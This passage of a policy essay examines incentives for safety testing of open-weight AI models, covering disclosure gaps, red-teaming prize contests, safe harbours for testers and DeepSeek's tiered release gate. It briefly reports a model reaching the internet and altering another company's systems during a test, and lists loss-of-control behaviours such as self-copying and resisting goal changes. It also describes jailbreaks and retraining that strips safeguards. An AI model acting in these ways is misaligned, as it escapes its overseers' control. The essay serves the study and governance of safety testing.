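| gpt-oss, August 2025 | A separate paper on harmful retraining, tested before release |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | No mention of tests for biological or chemical risks |
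| GLM-5, 2026 | No details of tests for biological or chemical risks |
| DeepSeek V4, 2026 | No mention of tests for biological or chemical risks |

Interest in a new model peaks almost immediately, so a safety report published weeks later has little influence on early users. DeepSeek added 12 pages about R1 for a peer-reviewed paper rather than for the launch, which suggests that academic publishing can reward disclosure when the market does not.

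### When a test can cost a company its release

Meta has disclosed much more about its testing of a closed model than of an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) says that the documentation for Llama 4 mentioned expert tests of whether the model could help with weapons but did not disclose the methods. In 2026, Meta published a long account of its tests for chemical and biological risks in Muse Spark, a closed model, and concluded that the model could be "high risk" without protections and "moderate or lower" with them.

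The difference may have more to do with the law than with openness, because California's reporting requirement took effect between the two releases.

A worrying test result causes more trouble for an open-weight developer than for a company that sells hosted access. The hosted company can add filters and launch anyway, while the open-weight developer may have to retrain the model, delay it or cancel the release. A developer determined to publish therefore has some reason to test less thoroughly. Özcan and colleagues also point out that when one company withholds a model it considers too dangerous, another can release a similar one after minimal testing. The careful company then loses the attention a release would have brought, without preventing the harm.

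Zhipu's recent releases show that a developer can do more. GLM-5.2 refused none of the safety nonprofit SaferAI's hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Before releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, Zhipu gave selected security partners two weeks to test the model and published its scores on two hacking benchmarks. Two weeks is short, but it let the partners report problems while Zhipu could still decide not to release the weights.

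### Outside tests that reward nobody

Independent tests could reward careful developers if customers could see which ones did well. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, assessed the security of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. But CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that their results neither win nor lose them customers.

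Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, does name developers in its results. Its monitoring platform initially tracked models from 15 companies for risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform, argues that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026, and the next month AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Customers can use the named results to choose safer models, but the results are not evidence that they do so.

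The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu published the weights. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed better at resisting manipulation than other Chinese open models. Public credit like the second finding might encourage a developer to do more, but it came too late to affect this release.

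### Papers, grants and jobs

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. On average, these safety papers had about twice as many citations as AI papers in general. The figures mostly predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the share may have changed.

The citation advantage of safety papers is a poor guide to what a researcher would gain from another ten hours of testing. A few famous attacks and benchmarks can raise the average a great deal, and a routine test that finds nothing seldom becomes a paper, so safety work could still earn less recognition despite its higher average.

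Funding and staff numbers are also small. Britain's AISI opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. That is roughly a tenth of what Kotasthane and colleagues think it costs to train one frontier open-weight model. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. Such counts probably miss many academics and product engineers who do some testing.

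These figures don't show whether people earn less for evaluation than for capability work. The best evidence would be pay and promotion records for people of similar ability in both kinds of job, like the wage data that economists used to study Apache's contributors. Without such records, the claim that evaluators earn less rests on theory and on how little testing developers report.

### Safety research that open weights make possible

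An open release can increase the total amount of safety research even if the developer did almost none. Meta makes a version of this argument in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which says openness lets it learn from independent assessments of its models. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek R1 with making possible independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. One of their examples comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models and needs their weights to do so.

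Red-teaming open models can also improve closed ones. Zou and colleagues developed their attack on open models because they needed the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. The same changes often worked on closed chatbots, whose developers could then try to block them.

But much outside testing does not need the weights. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...* (Ma and 20 co-authors, 2026) reports tests of both closed and open models. Some researchers have even shown that retraining removes a closed model's safeguards, using services that let customers retrain the model without downloading it.

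Other research needs more than the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the resulting model resisted thousands of steps of harmful retraining. It could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer. Researchers have to train a model themselves to run such an experiment, so a company that publishes weights but not training data gives them limited help.

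The timing also makes outside research less useful for open models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss in the same way, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. If outsiders find a flaw in an open model, the developer can fix the next version, but many people will keep using the old one.

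Outsiders respond to the same rewards as everyone else, so they are likely to focus on famous models and surprising attacks. People have published thousands of variants of open text models specifically to remove safeguards, and Casper and colleagues say researchers still lack good ways to test models on that scale. A developer that relies on outsiders for testing may therefore get several clever papers about its main model but hardly any routine tests of the versions people actually run.

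The evidence that developers report too little testing is fairly strong, because several independent reviews found the same gaps. The evidence for the benefits of openness is mostly good examples, which show that some research needs the weights but not how much research each release makes possible. The gain is probably largest for a model like R1, which let outsiders study abilities they could not study before, and small for a model much like those already available. Researchers could measure the gain by counting the flaws that outsiders found only because they had the weights, then checking how many of those flaws developers fixed in later models.

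## Rewarding the people who do safety work

Researchers get less recognition for routine safety tests than for striking attacks. A university, funder or company that wants more routine tests has to decide whom to reward, for what and when, and who will check the work. It can use academic credit, prizes, grants or changes in what journals and conferences publish.

| Instrument | Example | Reward | When it comes |
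|---|---|---|---|
| Academic credit | Graduate assessment at Zhejiang University of Technology | 1 to 3 points for open-source code | After the work |
| Prize | OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | $50,000 for each of ten winners | After judging |
| Grant | Britain's Alignment Project, 2026 | Up to £1 million | Before the work |
| Publication reform | Registered reports | Guaranteed publication | After review of the plan, before the results |

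### Whom to reward

Academic credit helps students and junior staff, who most need a record that others will recognise. Item 11 of China's "AI+" opinions does not define an open-source contribution, so a university could already count evaluations and disclosures of flaws alongside code and models. The number of points awarded would matter more than the wording of the rule. If a student at the Zhejiang school could earn 3 points for a safety test and 20 for a top journal paper, they would still have good reason to write the paper.

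Grants mostly go to established teams. In February 2026 the Alignment Project made its first awards, about £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average award was about £450,000, and the UK AI Security Institute caps awards at £1 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications, so about one in 13 succeeded. The winning projects range from mathematics to cognitive science. With so much competition among new ideas, a team that wanted to rerun known tests on every new open model would probably not get a grant.

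Prizes are open to people without institutional backing. OpenAI announced a $500,000 contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models, on the day it published the weights (Infosecurity Magazine). Teams had three weeks to submit up to five previously unreported flaws. The contest attracted over 5,900 participants (MCML, *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge*, 2025) and more than 600 submissions (ndurner, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*).

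With ten prizes, fewer than 2% of submissions won money, and the prize money averaged about $830 across all submissions. If a typical team spent 40 hours, OpenAI got 24,000 hours of testing for roughly $21 an hour. Many entrants probably wanted recognition as much as money. MCML, a research centre in Munich, publicised one team's place in the top 20 as an award. Holistic AI, which sells software for AI governance, used its place among the ten winners to promote its product.

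Fifteen teams presented their work at a workshop in October. One of the attacks also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so OpenAI learned about more than gpt-oss from the contest. But the contest began only after the weights were public, too late to change the released model.

### What to reward

The contest rules favoured dramatic attacks. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) lists five scores from 0 to 10 for each flaw: how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how new the flaw is, how easily others can reproduce it, and how much others can learn from the method. A known flaw scored zero for novelty, and a team that tested the model thoroughly but found no flaws had nothing to submit.

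The rules also excluded retraining, so outsiders could not win a prize for checking OpenAI's own tests of that danger. A sponsor who cared about coverage could pay a fixed fee for completing an agreed list of tests and keep a smaller prize for unexpected findings.

The organisers of an earlier contest tried to reward more than a single clever prompt. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) records that they submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. To win, they had to show that a claim in the model card was false. One such claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. One bad answer could not disprove that claim,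 so entrants needed statistics.

Most entrants arrived with single prompts that got past the model's safeguards. To keep them engaged, the judges introduced a $50 payment for an interesting single prompt and reserved $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Entrants then mass-produced small variations to collect $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for that kind of attack. But the small payments had some value. One security engineer who was frustrated at first stayed because of them and went on to demonstrate systematic failures, earning $2,350 in all.

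The prize for the best single submission went to a report showing that OLMo invented summaries of laws that did not exist. Its author had earned a first bounty with a trick to get past the safeguards, but this time just asked the model about the fake laws. The judges asked for 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, then changed the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. The report was useful safety work, but it would have looked unimpressive in a contest for the most severe attack.

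Researchers can also earn credit for safety when they have really made progress in general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how often this might happen. It combined each chat model's results on a range of ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. For MT-Bench, which developers use to measure how well a model follows people's wishes, the correlation was 78.7%. Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. A laboratory could therefore improve its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and call the result a safety advance.

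The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may have changed, but a funder can still use the method. It could ask applicants to report the correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend, or to compare models of similar ability. It should not reject every test that tracks capability, because a test of whether a model can help make a weapon ought to give more worrying results as models improve. The correlation is a problem only when someone presents a better score as evidence of better safety.

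### Who checks the work

McGregor and colleagues describe judging each of the 200 OLMo reports as a "mini-peer review". They saved time by doing easy checks first and sent most reports back at that stage. Their software recorded every prompt and answer, so entrants could not hide attempts that didn't support their case. Some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry. After struggling with Japanese and Korean, the judges asked entrants to use English.

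Developers know their own models best but have a reason to play down flaws. Three of the seven judges in the gpt-oss contest worked for OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic and AISI. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used software to judge the attacks in a contest with a $171,800 prize fund, and AISI staff reviewed appeals by hand. Automated judging makes a large contest affordable, but contestants will look for weaknesses in the judge as well as in the model.

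A company can also check findings in secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the hosted model answer five sensitive biology questions. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for dangerous biology, but it removes the career benefit of a public result, so the money alone has to attract researchers. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the company fixed the problem.

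### Paying before the result is known

A grant pays the researcher even if the test finds nothing, but gives little reason to finish a dull project well. A prize gives a strong reason to finish, but pays nothing if the test finds nothing. Registered reports, a format the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, partly avoid both problems. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that reviewers judge the question and method before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

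Registered reports contain many more negative results than ordinary papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary articles. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they already doubt. However, registered reports do not seem to be duller or worse. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated them as more rigorous and no less novel than ordinary papers on similar topics.

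Machine learning has adopted parts of this idea. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Researchers have also organised workshops for negative results and a yearly challenge to reproduce published papers. A benchmark track rewards people for building tests, but not for running them on later models.

Ordinary peer review is also too slow for model releases. The medical journal *BMJ Open* took a median of 55 days to reach a first decision in 2017, while interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks. A journal could avoid this delay by approving a test plan once and then publishing a short report each time someone applied it to a new model.

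### Badges and what they certify

Some journals have tried a much cheaper reward, a badge on papers whose authors share their data. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* found that the share of *Psychological Science* articles reporting open data rose from under 3% before the badges to 39% in the first half of 2015, while comparison journals hardly changed. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* found a rise of only 7.6 percentage points in data sharing at that journal and no effect on code sharing.

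Journals that adopt badges may differ from others in ways that also encourage sharing. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) therefore reports a randomised trial that offered a badge to some authors and not to others. Authors shared data for two of the 57 papers in the badge group and two of the 54 in the other group. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect, but it does not support the idea that a badge alone would persuade many people to do extra work, and testing a model's safety usually takes more work than uploading a file.

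A badge is also weak evidence of quality unless someone checks the contents. In the *BMJ Open* trial, a dataset counted if it opened and contained data. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 *Psychological Science* articles with open-data badges. The checkers succeeded without help for nine articles and with the authors' help for six more, but could not fully reproduce the other ten.

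### A university rule and its cost

A university could avoid this weakness by giving credit for a safety evaluation only after someone else had reproduced it. The rule might work like this:

1. The student submits a plan that names the exact weights, the prompts, the number of trials and how close a second result must be to count as a match.
2. A member of staff spends two hours deciding whether the test is worth doing and whether anyone has already done it.
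3. The student runs the test and hands over the code and all the outputs, with any dangerous material in a restricted store.
4. A paid tester from another university, chosen by lot, runs it again.
5. The student gets credit if the results match, whether or not the model failed the test.

Suppose that 40 students submit plans each year and staff approve 30. Staff time costs $80 an hour. Each attempt to reproduce a result takes 12 hours of work at $40 an hour, plus $240 of computing. If students do no better than the psychologists with badges, the first attempt will succeed for 11 of the 30 tests. The other 19 will need a second attempt with the student's help, which will succeed for seven.

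| Step | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plans | 40 | $160 | $6,400 |
| First attempts to reproduce | 30 | $720 | $21,600 |
| Second attempts | 19 | $720 | $13,680 |
| Whole scheme | | | $41,680 |

The university would pay about $2,300 for each of the 18 tests that earned credit. If every test reproduced the first time, the total would fall to $28,000, or about $930 per test. Students who knew a stranger would rerun their work would probably prepare it better than the psychologists did. Very large models such as Kimi K3 would cost more to run. Even so, one of OpenAI's ten prizes would fund the scheme for a year.

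Students could still choose trivial tests, since the simplest ones are the easiest to reproduce. Reviewing plans is the main protection against this, and a limit of one credited test per student each year would remove the reward for submitting dozens. The university should pay testers the same amount whatever they find, so that they have no financial reason to approve a friend's work. Requiring a second tester to reproduce the result suits open weights especially well, because both testers can use exactly the same model, whereas a company might change a hosted model between the two attempts.

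### Protecting testers from lawsuits and bans

Rewards will achieve less if people fear punishment for testing. Companies' terms of service often forbid users to seek harmful answers, even for research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It proposes a safe harbour in which companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and would try not to suspend their accounts. A university or other independent body could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

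In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Their proposal would protect researchers from lawsuits by companies but not from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

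OpenAI widened its protections after reading an early draft. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard promise for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. For example, OpenAI selects its outside red-teamers through applications, and Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it before they publish a flaw.

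People who download weights have much less to fear. They have no account to lose, and the developer cannot see their prompts. The American computer fraud law that worries testers of hosted models concerns unauthorized access to a computer, which is hardly an issue on a researcher's own machine. Longpre and colleagues say this freedom helped make Meta's Llama 2 one of the most popular models for independent testing.

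Some legal risks remain. A licence can restrict what people do with the weights, and Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits. Researchers who rent cloud machines to run a model as large as Kimi K3 are bound by the cloud company's terms. HackerOne's promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which might not include a copy of the model on someone else's computer. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal even to possess, regardless of who runs the model or why.

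Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which to use. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The system they built, also called FLARE-AI, lets a researcher send one form to several developers, security agencies and databases. It gives separate guidance for material that is illegal to possess.

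Open weights make reporting harder in another way. With a hosted model, a 90-day delay gives the company time to fix the flaw for everyone. With an open model, the developer can warn the main hosts, but downloaded copies will stay vulnerable after the 90 days, and the flaw may also affect thousands of adapted versions with different owners. Longpre and colleagues leave tracing flaws through adapted models to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a university that gives credit for disclosed flaws should ask whether the report reached the main hosts and adapters as well as the original developer.

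## Making release depend on safety work

Prizes and course credit reward the people who test models, while a release gate puts pressure on the developer. Under a gate, the developer cannot publish the weights until it has met a condition, such as completing a set of tests. It then has to do the testing to get the adoption and prestige that a release brings. The condition has to apply before publication, because afterwards the developer already has the attention and nobody can recall the weights.

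In Holmström and Milgrom's model, rewards for capability work draw effort away from testing. Requiring tests before release limits this, since a developer can't collect the full reward for capability work without doing them. But the requirement gives the developer no reason to do more than the minimum.

How much a developer will spend on passing depends on its alternative. Suppose that releasing the weights is worth *R* to a company, offering only hosted access is worth *H*, testing costs *T*, and the chance of passing is *s*. A company that fails can still offer hosted access, so it will take the tests only if:

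*s* × (*R* − *H*) > *T*

If *R* is $30 million, *H* is $20 million and the chance of passing is 80%, the company would pay up to $8 million for testing. If a bigger lead over free models raised *H* to $29 million, it would pay at most $800,000. A gate therefore has the most influence over companies that gain a lot from openness, and little over a company well ahead of the free alternatives. In Habibi's analysis, a company with such a lead would rather charge for access anyway.

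### DeepSeek's gate

DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in June 2026. On 3 December, it posted a 12-page summary of an internal risk policy on its website. In it, DeepSeek promises to keep releasing open weights, but some models will have to meet extra conditions first, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidx.

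DeepSeek assesses hosted access and open weights separately because downloaded models come without its server filters, as 刘 reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). A model cleared for hosted access does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The policy covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists some of the behaviour that DeepSeek includes in this domain, such as a model copying itself, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals.

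In each domain, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model that can deceive people but rarely tries would get a different assessment from one that often tries. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators test the model again with the server filters off.

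They then compare the model with two reference groups, the best open-weight models and the leading closed models that customers can use through an interface. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers for each domain:

| Tier | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict protections, a test without server filters and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
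| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to assess how close the remaining risk comes to a level it would not accept. ChinaTechNews reports that the categories draw on a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. DeepSeek also estimates the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and how much the release would add to the risk, both alone and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

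The approving body is a new ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may invite outside experts, but several of its own members will work on the products it can delay. However, DeepSeek requires the teams that run safety tests to be independent of those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews.

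DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. Besides the usual technical details, the card must confirm that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, name the domains covered, summarize the results (including any from outsiders) and give the reasons for the release. This would improve on the documentation for DeepSeek V4, which did not mention tests for biological or chemical risks.

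In late November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) had rated that model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and closed models in every domain tested, which would probably make it L1 in all of them. The stricter conditions may therefore have no effect until DeepSeek builds a model that matches the best open one in some domain. Even then, DeepSeek would rely on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. The best evidence that DeepSeek will keep them would be a release it delayed even though the delay clearly hurt the company.

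### A model that is dangerous in one domain

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is good at hacking but unremarkable otherwise. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. Real evaluators would have to combine many tests and use their judgement.

| Domain | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 80 | 60 | L2 |
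| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 70 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 30 | L1 |

The new model's average score is 46, below the best open model's 51. DeepSeek ignores the average, so the hacking score alone triggers the L2 conditions.

DeepSeek could launch the hosted version first, if that version passed its own assessment. With the server filters on, the model might complete only a few of the hacking tasks. That result would support hosted access, but it wouldn't help DeepSeek judge the download, so the company would also need results without the filters.

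The red-line analysis might then assess whether the model can break into a defended network without an expert's help. If it can find individual flaws but can't combine them into an attack, there may be a reasonable safety margin. DeepSeek would also have to strengthen the model's protections, preferably with measures that still work after release. It could filter the training data, but this is harder for hacking than for biology because much of the knowledge used in hacking is also useful for ordinary programming.

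The company would next consider releasing the model in stages, perhaps by giving security firms early access, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has proposed a longer process that, according to SmarterX, starts with monitored hosted access and moves towards open weights only as the evidence supports each step. This gives the developer data on real usage before it releases weights it can't recall, but it also gives the developer more time to charge for access.

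Finally, the ethics committee would vote. If it approved the release, DeepSeek would have to explain why in the model card. If it refused, the three L1 ratings would not override that decision, but DeepSeek could keep the model as a hosted service, publish an older version, or try to reduce the model's hacking ability and test it again.

### Gates that others could impose

DeepSeek can change its own policy at any time. An outside body could impose a release condition that is harder to abandon, but only if that body controls something the developer wants or has the legal power to stop the release.

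| Gate | Who checks | Cost of non-compliance | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding or computing time | The funder, or testers it hires | Lost or delayed support | Researchers who fear delays and paperwork |
| Government purchasing | The buyer, or a state testing body | Lost government contracts | Agencies that want the newest model, and companies that install it |
| Export licence | The trade ministry, with technical advisers | An illegal release and legal penalties | Developers, chip makers and cloud companies |
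| Antitrust safe harbour | Independent evaluators | Probably the loss of legal protection | Laboratories that fear copying, and critics of cooperation between large companies |

South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver's team from the national model contest, partly for using Alibaba's weights, which shows that a funder can enforce conditions. The ministry could make a safety test a condition too. If a Chinese province withheld a tenth of a $40 million to $100 million computing voucher until it received safety test results, the developer would have $4 million to $10 million at stake.

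A funder should pay for completed tests regardless of the results, because a developer that loses money over a bad result has a reason to test less rigorously. The funder would need a separate rule about whether a model that does badly can be released. Neither rule would do much to influence a company like DeepSeek, which can raise billions from private investors.

A purchasing rule would affect DeepSeek only indirectly. Any city can use R1 without paying the company, so DeepSeek would lose little revenue if governments refused to buy untested models. The companies that install and support R1 would lose more and might press DeepSeek for test results. DeepSeek would also lose some prestige, since Chinese government offices were early and visible users of its models. But the rule would not stop it from publishing the weights.

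An export licence requirement could stop publication, at least by a law-abiding domestic company. China's draft rules would license open releases automatically, but the commerce ministry could instead make the licence conditional on test results. July's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposes prohibiting open weights, and its signatories would probably object to an American version of the rules. A licence requirement is not a prohibition if developers can realistically obtain the licence, but a slow licensing office could hold back a model until newer ones had overtaken it.

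Some American proposals would require checks on all frontier models before release, instead of using trade law. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory independent evaluation of whether a frontier model is safe to release. It would define frontier models by their amount of training and their capability. Under President Biden, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, had recommended that the government define which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

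Requiring an evaluation before release can constrain developers less than it appears to. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, the American government's testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. A developer would therefore face a real obstacle only if CAISI had enough staff to test every frontier model on time and another authority was willing to act on the results.

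The voluntary American review of August 2026 gives CAISI 30 days of early access to closed models but exempts open weights, according to Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. Tech Brew suggests that the administration may want more American open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects to the exemption, citing Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and that plan would have exempted the new version from the review.

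### A legal reward for releasing

A developer safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets certain conditions before publishing weights. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed one based on antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Leading American laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies. The think tank proposed that, in return, they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

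The government would not have to pay for the releases. Legal permission to cooperate costs it little but is worth more to a leading laboratory than a small grant. A regular schedule would also help businesses that now choose Chinese models because they can't tell when the next American one will appear.

DeepSeek generally wants to publish, so it has a reason to pass the evaluation. But a laboratory that joined the scheme only for the antitrust protection might prefer to fail, since it could then cooperate with its rivals and keep its weights private. Evaluators would therefore have to check whether laboratories were exaggerating their models' dangers as well as hiding them. One remedy would be to withdraw the protection from any laboratory that failed the evaluation and did not publish a less capable model by a fixed date.

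Laboratories may also think they would have to give up too much. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Critics of large technology companies could object that laboratories would gain too much, because competitors allowed to share information about threats might also agree to limit output or divide up customers. A narrow list of permitted topics would reduce that danger.

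This proposal would not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm its model caused. A safe harbour against such lawsuits would be a much larger concession, especially if it covered every developer that completed a checklist. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework it examined.

### Thresholds that rise with each release

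DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already published. In early July 2026, GLM-5.2 was among the best open-weight models at hacking, so a slightly better model would have been L2 under DeepSeek's policy. After Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July, that same model could have been L1. It would then no longer have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it was no safer.

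This could defeat the purpose of the gate over several releases. In the earlier example, the best open model scored 50 for cyberattacks. Suppose that DeepSeek's experts would refuse to publish anything above 85. If rivals published models at 60, 70, 80 and then 90, a DeepSeek model that scored 88 would be L1. It would exceed the experts' limit, but L1 would not require them to check.

One reasonable defence of relative thresholds is that withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download a more dangerous one. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton made a similar point in 2023 using the concept of marginal risk, which ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* explains as the danger that an open release adds relative to closed models. A gate that ignored marginal risk could penalise careful developers without making anyone safer.

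The defence is weaker when the new model is cheaper to run, easier to retrain or better in a particular language, because it may then help people who couldn't use the stronger one. It also fails if every developer reasons this way, since each small addition becomes the baseline for the next. DeepSeek's evaluators are supposed to estimate cumulative risk, which could reveal the problem. A safer rule would keep the relative tiers but require a red-line analysis whenever a model passed a fixed level, regardless of what competitors had released.

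The upper threshold also moves, but it depends on which closed models customers can use. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their next models for internal use, the closed reference group would stop improving. DeepSeek could then reach L3 with a less capable model, so its gate would become stricter even though no one had decided to tighten it.

### When a test creates a legal risk

A company may avoid testing if courts punish it more severely for dangers it knew about. Suppose a developer strongly suspects a weakness in its model and sees a 10% chance that the weakness will lead to a successful lawsuit. A court would award $20 million if the developer had not known of the weakness and $80 million if it had known and released the model anyway. A test would cost $500,000. Fixing the weakness would cost $7 million and remove the legal risk.

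| Choice | Expected cost if ignorance reduces damages | Expected cost if skipping the test counts as negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish without testing | $2 million | $8 million |
| Test, then publish unchanged | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Test, fix the weakness, then publish | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

In the first case, the developer saves money by not finding out about the weakness. In the second, a court treats the failure to run a reasonable test as negligence and awards the full $80 million, so testing and fixing the weakness becomes the cheapest choice. A mandatory test has a similar effect because the developer can no longer choose not to look.

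A limited safe harbour could help where the law is less clear. It might protect a developer that disclosed a weakness and fixed it, or prevent claimants from using a test report as their only evidence of fault. It should not protect a developer that found a serious weakness and published the weights unchanged. Courts would still have to decide which tests were reasonable, so a standard list of tests would help both honest developers and claimants.

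### Choosing an easy test

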